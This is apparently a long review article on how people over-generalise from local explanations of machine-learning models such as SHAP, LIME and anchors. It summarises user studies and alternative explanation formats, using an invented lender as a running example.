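ExSum tests whether a reader can predict other attributions, not whether they can predict the model's outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the output, so even a perfectly valid rule about stop words could mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a reviewer wrote "a" instead of "the".

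### How many explanations are enough?

Zhou and colleagues also simulated readers who had seen explanations of 1, 10 or 30 sentences. The simulated readers used three strategies. The first was to start from reasonable beliefs, for example that more positive words have higher attributions. The second was to use the range that contained the middle 90% of the attributions they had seen. The third was to make a separate rule for every word.

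Rules drawn from one sentence had low validity. With ten sentences, validity exceeded 80% only for the stop-word rule, and only when the reader used the middle 90% of attributions from randomly chosen sentences. The strategy that started from beliefs did badly overall because the beliefs were often wrong about this model. Separate rules for every word did best, but after 30 sentences there were more than 500 of them, too many for anyone to learn, and they covered less than 60% of the words in new sentences.

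Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word, using 300 sentences and a program that helped them adjust the ranges. The rules were valid for 89.4% of words in new sentences. However, the ranges were so wide that a randomly chosen attribution would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time.

Some of the nine rules were much more informative than others. The rule for strongly negative adjectives had a sharpness of 83.5%, compared with 40% for the rule for strongly positive words, at about the same validity. People can therefore generalise more safely from a harsh adjective with a large negative share than from a word of praise with a large positive share.

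The margin of error that a general rule needs can also depend on the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues studied a second model, which judged whether two questions meant the same thing, this time using LIME to explain its decisions. They expected a word that appeared in both questions to get about the same attribution in each. When the model judged that the questions differed in meaning, the two attributions were within 0.07 of each other about 90% of the time. When it judged that they matched, the margin had to be 0.18 to cover the same share of cases.

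### Why averaging can mislead

If a few explanations are not enough, one option is to compute one for every case and average them. The SHAP software averages the size of each feature's contribution over all the training cases, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative, and then ranks the features in a bar chart.

At the invented lender, using the same reference applicant as before, the job change has a share of −20 points for the 30 older job changers, −5 for the 10 younger ones and 0 for everyone else. The average size is 6.5 points, although no applicant has a share of that size. Age has a share of +15 for the younger job changers and 0 for everyone else, so its average size is 1.5. The chart would show the job change as more than four times as important as age, although for the younger job changers age's share is three times as large.

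Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, found the same problem in a model that, like the one in Kaur and colleagues' study, predicted incomes from 1994 US census data. Capital gains, the profits from selling assets, ranked third by average attribution at 0.73, ahead of weekly working hours at 0.43. Yet capital gains were among the three most influential features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. A reader who assumed from the chart of averages that capital gains were a top-three feature for everyone would be wrong about four people in five.

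Averages can also hide a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people. Capital losses ranked eighth by average attribution but second by range, the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attributions, because a few people had unusually large losses. Those losses could be genuine or errors in the data.

In 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten people who build machine-learning models. All ten used averaged rankings somewhere in their work, and some already knew that these could mislead. Seven then took part in a second study. They described a model using the usual ranking, then described it again after seeing three more, which ranked features by range, by range without the top and bottom 5% of values, and by how often each feature was among a case's three most influential.

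The extra rankings made participants less sure of their first descriptions. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals". Five used disagreements between the rankings to investigate the model or look for faults. Following up a feature that often ranked in the top three also revealed that some patients had a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped values. But participants worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in their jobs.

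Both rounds included charts showing how each feature's attributions varied across people, so participants could have noticed the problem the first time, but having the charts on the screen was not enough to make them use that information. The study doesn't show that their second descriptions were better calibrated, because nobody had to predict what the model would do. One participant said they no longer knew which ranking to trust, which could mean healthy caution or just confusion.

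### Predicting a model and describing its rule

An explanation can also misrepresent the case it explains, which makes it a poor basis for any general rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much this affects people's predictions. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at line graphs that a simulated AI system sorted into two classes. Each graph combined a random wiggle with either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B).

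The random wiggles contained peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed help to find the one that mattered. A heatmap showed where it was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. For one group the marked region matched the true location completely, and for the others it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the system's answer after each, and classified 20 more without feedback. They then described the pattern they thought the system used.

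| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two groups with the least correct heatmaps learned almost nothing. The difference in results between 100% and 85% correctness was too uncertain to show whether small errors matter. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants classified at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, and many of the others did little better than chance.

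Of those 23, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. A researcher who relied only on descriptions would have missed nearly half of the people who could predict the system. The nine may have misunderstood it, or they may have learned something they couldn't put into words, as people often do with visual patterns.

People who described the right pattern could usually predict well too, but only when the heatmap was perfect. In that group, 12 of the 14 people who described it also classified at least 16 graphs correctly. In the 85% group, only 8 of 17 did. Someone who knows the right rule can still apply it to the wrong part of a graph when the heatmap is slightly out of place, but Baer and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

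Across all the groups, people's ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to accuracy. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI system worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps.

The test was also easier in one way than the older job changer's task. Participants had a heatmap for every new graph, so they only had to carry over a way of reading heatmaps. She has to predict how the lender will treat her colleague without seeing an explanation of his score. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a heatmap that is 70% correct is worse than none.

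### What readers already know

Baer and colleagues used artificial graphs so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. Readers of real explanations usually have some of this knowledge, and Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that it determines what readers can learn. They separate three things a reader might want to know: what the right answer is, what the model will answer, and when the model will be wrong.

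Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the model can help a reader with no knowledge of the subject predict the model's answers. But once she has seen an answer, the explanation can't help her judge whether it is right. The proof concerns the most a perfectly rational reader could learn, so real readers may learn less.

They illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language and is looking at a model that sorts texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with the category "sports". The alien still doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell whether the model is right.

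The alien would also have no reason to expect the same of "tennis", whereas a human reader would expect it immediately. The human's knowledge of sports lets her draw a broader rule from the same explanation, but the rule may be wrong, because the model may never have learned to connect "tennis" with anything. The simulated readers in the ExSum study failed in a similar way when they relied on beliefs about words that didn't hold for the model.

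Chen and colleagues extend the argument to how a reader understands the whole model. Each case changes her intuitions about the model, which shape what she expects in the next case. A developer who knows the right answers can see when the model makes a mistake and estimate how many other cases the same fault affects. A judge who uses a model to predict whether defendants will reoffend doesn't know the right answers. She can learn from explanations how the model tends to behave, but she needs other knowledge to tell where it goes wrong.

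Intuition can also make readers reject a real pattern. Chen and colleagues describe a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. People who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood and may just name the city, which would explain what looks like an error. A reader who works this out has learned something about fake reviews in general, but would be wrong to expect "Chicago" to matter in reviews of Boston hotels, because the model's data came from hotels in Chicago.

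In an experiment with 242 people, Chen and colleagues confirmed that intuitions affect whether people accept a model's answers. Participants used two features of a person to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. They also saw a simulated model's prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of the features. They agreed with the model 71% of the time when the features were labelled "A" and "B", but 54% when they could see that the features were education and age. Nobody had to predict the model's answer to a new case, so the experiment doesn't test how intuitions affect generalising.

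### Judging whether the model itself generalises

Readers also have to judge how general the model's own rule is. They can get this wrong in the opposite direction, by treating a sensible general rule as a mistake. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI system that classified scenes near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with a concept-based explanation, a set of five other pictures that showed what the system had supposedly seen in the scene. If the scene showed someone walking on the tracks, for example, participants might see one of these sets:

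| What the five pictures showed | Average rating, all scenes (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes, away from tracks | 31.9 |

The second set suggests that the system has learned the general rule that anyone on the tracks is in danger, whatever they are doing. Müller expected participants to rate it as highly as the first set and higher than the third, in which the system seems to mistake walking for standing. Instead, they rated it lower than the first and about the same as the third. When they explained their ratings, some complained that the pictures were too different from one another.

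Participants may have had good reasons. Someone walking off the tracks is in less danger than someone sitting on them, so a system that ignores actions could miss something important. Five varied pictures also can't show whether the system can't tell different actions apart or recognises them and correctly disregards them.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore added a clearly irrelevant feature. All their scenes came from a railway testing facility, and the backgrounds differed only in appearance. An instruction video warned the 59 participants that a system whose pictures were too similar might fail to recognise other scenes.

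| Feature | Rating when all five pictures matched the scene | Rating when the pictures varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants should have preferred varied backgrounds, since a repeated background suggests that the system relies on the location to detect danger. Only five people clearly preferred variety, while 14 preferred the same background, and the small difference in the last row was not statistically significant. When the pictures varied in distance from the tracks, which meant the system had missed the most important feature, participants as a group still rated it higher if the background stayed the same.

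These ratings don't measure how far the participants would generalise. Someone could give a system a lower rating for showing varied pictures and still expect it to flag everyone on the tracks. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered an easier question, whether the background matters for danger, instead of whether the system relied on the background. A reader who makes that substitution could approve of a system that recognises danger only at the testing facility, and then expect it to work at an ordinary station.

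## Which ways of explaining keep readers from generalising too far?

If the older job changer's letter had named her age as well as her job change, she would have known which colleagues to warn. A lender can include this kind of information from the start. It can state the conditions under which an explanation holds, explain a group of decisions together, begin with a simple rule and add the exceptions, or describe the whole model alongside the single decision. Researchers have built tools for each of these approaches, but only some researchers tested whether their tools help people predict a model's decision in a new case. Others measured how satisfied people were or how well they made decisions.

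### Printing the conditions

Ribeiro and colleagues designed the rules in their 2018 paper *Anchors* to make the reach of an explanation visible. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to keep the model's output the same almost whatever the other features are. If the model *f* gives the output *f*(*x*) for a case *x*, the precision of a rule *A* is

$$\text{prec}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

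where *z* is a randomly altered copy of the case. The search starts with an empty rule, which covers everything. It tries adding each available condition, estimates the precision of each new rule from a sample of altered copies, keeps the most promising rules and extends them. It stops when it is confident that a rule's precision is above a chosen level, typically 95%. If several rules pass, it picks the one with the highest coverage.

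The invented lender's 100 applicants can stand in for the altered copies. The lender rejected the older job changer. It rejected 30 of the 100 applicants in all, so a rule with no conditions has a precision of 30%. Adding "changed jobs" raises this to 75%, and then adding "aged 30 or over" raises it to 100%. Unlike her SHAP attribution, the anchor includes her age, because the search also tests the rule on younger people.

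An anchor does not show what happens to people who don't meet its conditions. For an applicant who stayed in his job and got the loan, "has not changed jobs" is an anchor with 100% precision. If he mistakes it for a requirement, he will expect the lender to reject every job changer, when it approves the ten younger ones.

The evidence that anchors, a type of rule, help people predict a model's outputs is mixed. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons of rules with lists of weights. In the user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors made people's predictions more precise and less effortful in some tasks. Broader studies found that LIME, which lists weights, helped people predict a model's outputs better than rules did.

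Even a rule that states its conditions can omit one that matters. *REX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) describes a neural network that classified "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors gave the same explanation for both results, that the sentence contains "never" and "fails". A reader cannot tell from this explanation how the network would classify another sentence with both words.

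REX adds conditions about word positions. The rule for the first sentence now requires "never" to come directly before "fails", and the rule for the second requires "fails" to come at least two places after "never". To find such conditions, REX makes altered copies of a sentence by deleting words and swapping neighbouring ones, as well as making the usual replacements. It then runs Anchors or LIME as before, with word order as an extra feature.

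LIME's problem with "not bad" has a similar cause. For "Bob is not a bad boy", LIME gave both "not" and "bad" high positive weights, as if the model would also classify "Bob is a bad boy" as positive. REX gives the highest positive weight to "not" coming before "bad", and a negative weight to each word alone.

Liu and Zhang tested the Anchors version on 19 computer science undergraduates who had taken machine-learning courses but had never used explanation tools. In each of five tests, participants saw a sentence, the network's answer and the explanations. Then, for each of ten new sentences, they predicted the network's answer or said "I don't know". This design measures generalising directly, because it records both when people applied an explanation to a new case and whether they were right.

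| | Anchors | Anchors with REX |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences for which participants made a prediction | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| Predictions that were right | 48.3% | 87.3% |

With ordinary anchors, the predictions participants made were about as accurate as coin tosses. In one of the five tests, only 18.1% of their predictions were right, evidently because they were following a misleading pattern.

Liu and Zhang found that some participants applied ordinary anchors to sentences outside their scope. Strictly, an ordinary anchor covers only sentences of the same length as the original, so participants should have answered "I don't know" for sentences of other lengths. In 24.8% of all answers, they made a prediction for such a sentence anyway. If that percentage refers to the same answers as the first column of the table, more than half of the predictions people made with ordinary anchors were for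 sentences the anchors didn't cover. Participants rarely made this mistake with REX.

The test probably exaggerates the benefit of REX. The new sentences came from REX's own procedure of deleting and swapping words, so they contained exactly the changes that ordinary anchors ignore. The difference might be smaller on sentences that people write. Participants also appear to have used both kinds of explanation, and what they learned from one could have affected how they used the other. The result still suggests that the misuse happened because participants never saw the limit on length, which appeared only in the method's definition.

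Adding a condition usually narrows a rule, as the age condition did at the invented lender. The conditions in REX can widen it, because they hold wherever the words appear in a sentence. In a separate test without people, Liu and Zhang generated 10,000 variants of each of 2,210 sentences. With REX, the average coverage of anchors for the network in the user study rose from 5.1% to 12.3%, and their precision rose from 93.5% to 95.8%. For a network that detects anomalies in heart recordings, coverage rose from 4.6% to 8.7% but precision fell from 99.3% to 93.5%, though this test used only nine recordings.

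### Explaining a group of cases

A cohort explanation, which some researchers call a regional explanation, describes how a model treats a group of similar cases. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented model that predicts whether a patient has a disease from age and the share of relatives who have it. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, and only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few. Neither matters for older patients, because no small change in either feature would alter the prediction. A patient who knows which group she belongs to also knows roughly which other patients her explanation applies to.

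To judge whether a grouping is good, Meng and colleagues measure how far each person's own attribution lies from the average of their group:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{x \in X_j} \lVert a(x) - \bar{a}_j \rVert^2$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, *X<sub>j</sub>* is group *j*, *a*(*x*) is the list of shares for one case, and *ā<sub>j</sub>* is the group's average list. A low value means the group's explanation is close to right for each of its members. The formula always favours more groups, so the method adds a penalty once there are more groups than the user asked for.

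At the invented lender, the older job changers have shares of −20 for the job change and 0 for age, the younger ones have −5 and +15, and everyone else has 0 and 0. The formula gives these results:

| Groups | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| All 100 applicants together | 100.5 |
| Job changers, and everyone else | 33.75 |
| Older job changers, younger job changers, and everyone else | 0 |

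With three groups, every member's shares match the group's, whereas a single group gives everybody the same average shares, which match nobody's own. The older job changer would receive the explanation for job changers aged 30 or over and would know that it didn't cover her younger colleague.

These figures use the same reference applicant for everyone, but Meng and colleagues' method, CohEx, recalculates the shares inside each group. LIME and SHAP compute a person's shares partly from cases unlike that person, so two models that treat a group identically could still get different explanations for it if they treat other people differently. CohEx starts with a random grouping and computes each person's shares using only cases from the same group. It then regroups the cases by their new shares and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving.

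This correction could create a new misreading. Suppose CohEx puts all 40 job changers in one group and uses SHAP. Their average score is 47.5, and the older job changer's shares must add up to the difference between that average and her own score of 40. Everybody in the group changed jobs, so the job change gets 0 and her age gets −7.5. These shares accurately explain why she scored below the group's average. But if she reads the 0 as she would in an ordinary attribution, she will conclude that job changes don't affect this lender's scores.

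Readers also need to know which group a new case belongs to. CohEx assigns a case to the group whose central example is nearest, which a person can't easily check by looking at an application form. Meng and colleagues mention older methods that split cases with a decision tree, whose tests are easier to print and follow. They also mention VINE, an older method that groups people by the shape of their ICE curves. At the invented lender, the ICE curves for age have two shapes, one for people who stayed in their jobs and one for people who changed. Two groups would be enough, so the curve for job changers would show how the lender treats both the older applicant and her colleague.

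Meng and colleagues claim that CohEx works better than earlier methods, based on scores, such as *L*, that a program calculates from the model and the explanations. These scores measure whether an explanation would be right for the other members of a group, but not whether readers would apply it to those members and nobody else.

### Beginning with a rule and adding its exceptions

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) explain a general rule first and its exceptions later, much as physics students learn Newton's laws before the corrections for very high speeds. At the invented lender, the first lesson would be "start at 60 and take off 20 for a job change", and the second would be "for applicants under 30, add 30 back if they changed jobs". Together, they reproduce every score in the lender's table, and someone who forgets the second still has a rule that is right for most job changers.

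Bo and colleagues used a random forest that predicted house prices in King County, in the American state of Washington, from the number of bathrooms, living area, building grade and age. Their explanations are sums in which each feature's value is multiplied by a factor:

$$\text{estimated price} = \sum_r \big(w_r + \Delta w_r \cdot [\text{large house}]\big)\,x_r$$

The *w<sub>r</sub>* are base factors for houses under 2,500 square feet. The Δ*w<sub>r</sub>* are corrections that apply only to larger ones, since the square bracket equals 1 for a large house and 0 for any other. For example, the base factor for living area was $95,000 per thousand square feet, and large houses added another $120,000. The program that fits the factors minimises

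$$\sum_k \big(\text{estimate}_k - \text{model's price}_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_r |\Delta w_r|$$

The second term penalises every correction, so the program makes only those that improve the estimates enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ means fewer exceptions for the reader to remember.

The researchers compared this format with three others. A global explanation used one set of factors for all houses. A "subglobal" explanation used two unrelated sets, one for each size of house. A local explanation, made with LIME, used a new set for every house. For one 1,500-square-foot house, the local explanation subtracted $7,100 for each step up in building grade, so a reader who generalised from it would wrongly expect better-built houses to be cheaper.

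Local explanations were nevertheless the most accurate for the houses they explained. Their estimates differed from the model's price by $32,400 on average, compared with $48,500 for subglobal, $53,800 for incremental and $68,400 for global explanations.

In the main experiment, 160 crowd workers each used one of the four formats with 30 houses. For each house, they first predicted the model's price from the features alone. They then saw the explanation and predicted again, and finally saw the model's price. The first prediction tests whether people can apply what they learned from earlier houses to a new one.

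| Average error in predicting the model's price | Global | The other three formats |
|---|---|---|
| With the explanation on the screen | $145,100 | $66,000 |
| Without it | $270,100 | $172,600 |

In Bo and colleagues' study, errors grew for every explanation format once people had to predict without the explanation. For ordinary houses, people who had seen local explanations did about as well as those who had seen incremental or subglobal ones. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the understanding people gained from local explanations didn't last when the explanations were gone.

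The disadvantage of local explanations appeared with large houses, where the incremental and subglobal groups had errors about $104,600 lower than the comparison group. That comparison group seems to combine people who saw local explanations with people who saw global ones, and the global group did worse. The gap between incremental and local explanations alone is therefore probably smaller, though the analysis still ranks local explanations below incremental and subglobal ones for these houses.

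A likely reason is that the two better formats showed participants where the rule changed. Participants given local explanations saw different factors for nearly every house and had to work out for themselves that 2,500 square feet was an important boundary. When asked at the end to recall the fixed amount each explanation added or subtracted, the incremental group was also about $456,000 closer than the global and local groups, a large difference for amounts of roughly $700,000 to $1.7 million.

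Participants didn't notice that they had learned more from some formats than from others. Their ratings of how helpful the explanations were did not differ significantly between formats, so a customer survey would give a company no reason to replace local explanations with incremental ones.

This experiment measured generalising better than most, but under favourable conditions. It excluded another 336 people who failed screening questions on how to use the factors, so the results cover only those who could already read the explanations. Participants also learned the model's actual price after every house, while someone with a single letter from a lender gets no such feedback. They had to give a price each time and couldn't answer "I can't tell", so the results can't show whether any format made people aware of the limits of their knowledge.

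A smaller study with 14 students suggests that people don't always want one rule for every case. Most preferred factors that varied between houses, and one said it was unrealistic to use the same bathroom factor for every type of house. In contrast, all nine people interviewed about Alex's credit limit assumed that one applicant's trends held for everyone. Most people know that an extra bathroom is worth more in a mansion, but they have no comparable experience of credit models. Explanations of credit models may therefore need to state exceptions that people could work out for themselves with house prices.

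Readers also have to remember the exceptions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people with two kinds of explanation: rules, shown as decision trees that list conditions, and weights for each feature. Participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, and also changed one feature of a case to get a different answer. Weights helped most with wines, whose features had fairly separate and steady effects, while rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. But people found rules harder to recall than to read, and their predictions were significantly less accurate once they had to work from memory.

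This is a concern for anchors and other conditional rules, because a condition keeps the reader from generalising too far only while she remembers it. In the lending study by Chromik and colleagues, some participants had already left an important feature out of the rules they formed. If the older job changer remembers "changed jobs" but forgets "aged 30 or over", she will be using the rule with 75% precision again.

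Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested only global explanations, so their experiment doesn't show whether rules or weights make readers generalise further from a local one. They chose global explanations because they assumed that people tend to apply the same rules broadly instead of forming new ones for each case. To compare rules with weights, researchers would need to show some people an anchor and others a list of weights for the same decision, then ask both groups about cases that meet the anchor's conditions and cases that don't.

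### Adding background or a view of the whole model

A simpler approach is to leave the local explanation as it is and warn readers that it's local. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tried this with car insurance in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*. Their model multiplied an estimate of how often a driver would claim by an estimate of what a claim would cost. Because of this multiplication, a feature's effect in euros can differ from driver to driver even if each estimate is simple.

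Participants saw the price for Marianne, a fictional 43-year-old who shares a car with her daughter, and cards showing the SHAP value of each feature. Some also got background information, including a text on how the system sets prices and how to read the cards, an actuary's comment on why each feature matters, and a notice that the model ignores gender. Others could sort the cards and look up the price for different values of a feature. One screen, for example, showed that a driver paying €187.22 would pay €143.91 with a Citroën Saxo.

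The 80 participants, who had little knowledge of insurance or AI, answered "true", "false" or "I don't know" to each of 22 statements. They could consult the cards while answering, and rated their satisfaction afterwards.

| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards and background | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards and exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
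| Cards and both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Adding background and letting people explore the explanation each made them significantly more satisfied. Background raised the number of correct answers by 1.15 on average, which fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .06). Exploration made no significant difference to how well people understood the explanation.

Some of the 22 statements were about generalising, for example that a feature would probably affect another person's price differently. Bove and colleagues report only the total score, so it is unclear whether the background helped with these statements or with easier ones, such as whether a feature raised Marianne's price. Even a perfect score on the statements about generalising would be weak evidence that readers avoid generalising too far, because someone can agree that people differ and still use Marianne's numbers when a friend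 asks about insurance.

The exploration feature may have failed partly because the alternative prices it showed were all still about Marianne. Bove and colleagues intended them to show readers that an explanation holds for only one person, but each was the price for Marianne with one of her features changed. A screen that showed the same car with two different drivers would have made the point directly.

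Another option is to explain the whole model alongside the single decision. Radensky, Downey and colleagues tested this with a program that recommends research papers, in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (first circulated in 2021). The program scores each paper by adding up weights for the terms in it. The local explanation listed two to four terms that had raised a particular paper's score, while the global explanation listed the 80 terms most important to the user's whole feed.

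In this model a term has the same weight in every paper, so a reader can safely assume that a term that helped one paper will help another. But readers can still generalise wrongly because a local explanation leaves out some terms. One feed was supposed to cover misinformation on social media, but the model had learned to favour papers about the coronavirus. A local explanation might list "fake news" and "twitter", and a reader would then expect the feed to include misinformation about elections. The global list included "covid", so readers could notice the problem.

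In a first study with 30 computer science researchers, people who had both explanations were more confident that they could explain how the system should improve than people who had only one. The difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and confidence is a poor measure of understanding.

In a second study, 30 researchers ranked three new papers as they thought the system would. The system ranked one on-topic paper low because of the model's bias, so participants who understood the bias should have put it last. Radensky and colleagues found no significant difference between local explanations, global explanations and both together. The study had few participants, and each gave only one ranking per condition, so it could have missed even a fairly large benefit.

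People with only the global list finished this ranking faster than people with both explanations, but only for the misinformation feed. A follow-up with time limits found no clear advantage for any format. Having both may also lead readers to neglect one of them. In the first study, participants opened local explanations 9.3 times on average when they had only those, and 2.7 times when they also had the global list. The layout may have contributed, since only people without the global list could keep several local explanations open at once.

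In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared local explanations with broader ones in decisions about loans and job applicants. They reanalysed data from 242 people in two earlier experiments. Each participant saw an AI system's recommendation, the system's confidence in it, and either a list of feature contributions or what Cau and Spano call a model-centric explanation.

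When the recommendation was right, people shown feature contributions decided correctly more often. The regression results imply an increase from about 49% to 59% when the system's confidence was low, and from about 73% to 81% when it was high. When the recommendation was wrong and the system's confidence was low, feature contributions made people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more likely to copy the mistake. They made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy it.

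That second result is based on 133 decisions, and its size is unclear. Cau and Spano give copying rates of 11% to 28% in their text, but their regression implies rates of 62% to 81% in the hiring task.

These results don't show whether local or global explanations make people generalise further. Participants decided whether to accept a recommendation, with a new explanation for every case. Someone could do this well and still be unable to predict what the system would recommend for the next applicant. Also, the model-centric explanation in the loan experiment was an anchor, which lists conditions but explains only one decision, so half of the comparison was between two kinds of local explanation.

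### Changing what readers expect of the model

The methods described so far give readers more facts about the model. Others are meant to change what readers already assume, such as that the model thinks the way they do.

A company could describe its model in less human terms, writing "the program calculates a score" instead of "our assistant considers your application". In 2024, Inie and colleagues compared human-like and plain descriptions of systems, but they measured how much people trusted the systems, not how far people generalised. Trust can't be used as a measure of generalising, because the older job changer might distrust a lender that calls its model a program and also be more certain that the program will take 20 points off her colleague's score.

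Another way is to show readers a case that contradicts what they expect. In Bayesian teaching, a program works out what a reader would conclude from each possible set of examples and favours the sets that would bring her closest to the truth:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(\text{examples} \mid \text{true model}) \propto P_{\text{reader}}(\text{true model} \mid \text{examples})$$

Suppose the older job changer is 90% sure that the lender takes 20 points off everyone who changes jobs, and gives a 10% chance to the true theory, that younger people gain from changing jobs. If the lender showed her another job changer over 30, who also scored 40, both theories would fit equally well and her belief in the true one would stay at 10%. A job changer under 30, who scored 70, would fit only the true theory and raise her belief in it to 100%. A teacher using the formula would therefore be ten times as likely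 to show her the younger applicant as the older one, whereas a lender that picked a typical job changer would usually show her somebody like herself.

Yang and co-workers used this method in a 2021 experiment with an image classifier. They chose examples to make people less likely to assume that the classifier would label a picture as they would. Because participants had to predict the classifier's labels, the experiment came closer to measuring how people generalise than the studies of trust and satisfaction. But this belief projection is only one source of overgeneralising, and an example that corrects it may not correct the others.

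To choose a useful example, the explainer has to guess correctly what the reader believes. The younger applicant's score would correct a reader who thinks every job changer loses 20 points, but it wouldn't help one who expects the lender to be lenient with people whose employers closed down. That reader would need to see an applicant over 30 who lost his job that way and still scored 40.

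## Can a reader be corrected after generalising too far?

Suppose the older job changer at the invented lender has told her younger colleague that he will lose 20 points if he changes jobs. The lender could give her more information about its model, or tell her that her explanation never covered him. Xuan and colleagues tried the first approach in the later stages of their 2026 interviews about Alex's credit limit. It didn't work reliably, so they built a chatbot that does both and tested it in a trial with 316 people.

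### Adding more explanations

In the first stage of the interviews, the nine participants read each explanation of Alex's score separately and often drew conclusions it didn't support. In the second stage, they saw the SHAP values, the counterfactual and the ICE curves on one dashboard. Together, these contained the answers to all four questions about Alex. Participants answered the questions again and said which explanation they had used for each.

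People still overreached when they had the dashboard, which suggests that a lack of information wasn't the only cause. They often picked the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for several questions. One participant said of the SHAP values, "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for", and relied on the ICE curves alone, even to judge how much each feature had contributed to Alex's score, which ICE curves don't show.

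Other participants took agreement between explanations as confirmation. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, thought the SHAP values agreed, and concluded that the curves were a valid way to rank features. Another believed that Alex's number of loans had helped him because it was at the peak of the curve. This participant took the counterfactual as further proof because it didn't include an increase in the number of loans. But a counterfactual can leave out a feature just because smaller changes to other features would reach the target score.

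Agreement of this kind is weak evidence for a general rule because all the explanations describe the same applicant. For the older job changer, the SHAP value of the job change is −20, her score in the counterfactual without it is 20 points higher, and her ICE curve for job changes shows the same gap. All three are right about her, but none tests her rule on anyone younger. Her ICE curve for age does, since it shows that a job changer under 30 would score 70. But she has little reason to look at it when the other three results agree.

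In the third stage, each participant chose one explanation to examine further and asked a chatbot questions about the model. A language model identified the kind of explanation each question needed, and separate software calculated it to reduce the risk that the chatbot would make up numbers. The chatbot did not tell participants when or why a question couldn't be answered from their original explanation.

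Participants often kept their misreadings after this too. One who had chosen the SHAP values found it "very confusing" that a chart of feature importance across all applicants gave a different ranking. Another read the SHAP values but still believed the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones. A third questioned why ICE curves couldn't rank features and preferred to keep using the curves.

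These examples come from nine people, and Xuan and colleagues do not count how many corrected themselves. By the third stage, participants had answered the same questions four times, once for each explanation and once with the dashboard, and had explained their reasoning aloud. This may have made them more attached to their answers than someone reading a letter at home. Still, the examples show that a reader can keep a mistaken reading even after receiving the information needed to correct it.

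### Telling people what is wrong

Educational psychologists have studied a similar problem with scientific misconceptions. A refutation text states a common mistaken belief, says it is wrong, and explains what is right. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives an example about the peregrine falcon. The text says that many people believe the bird is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, that this is not true, and that its last subspecies came off the list in 1999. An ordinary text would mention only the 1999 removal.

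According to one theory that Xuan and colleagues draw on, people don't erase a mistaken belief when they learn the correct one. Both stay in memory and compete. If a text brings both to mind together, the reader can notice the conflict and is more likely to rely on the correct belief the next time the subject comes up. This would explain why the chatbot in the interviews often failed to correct people, since it gave new information without mentioning the old belief.

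Refutation texts work better than ordinary texts on average. Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 learners and found an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations, or 0.28 after adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues combined 76 studies in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2024) and found an advantage of 0.37. That advantage means the average reader of a refutation text would do better than about 64% of people who read an ordinary one.

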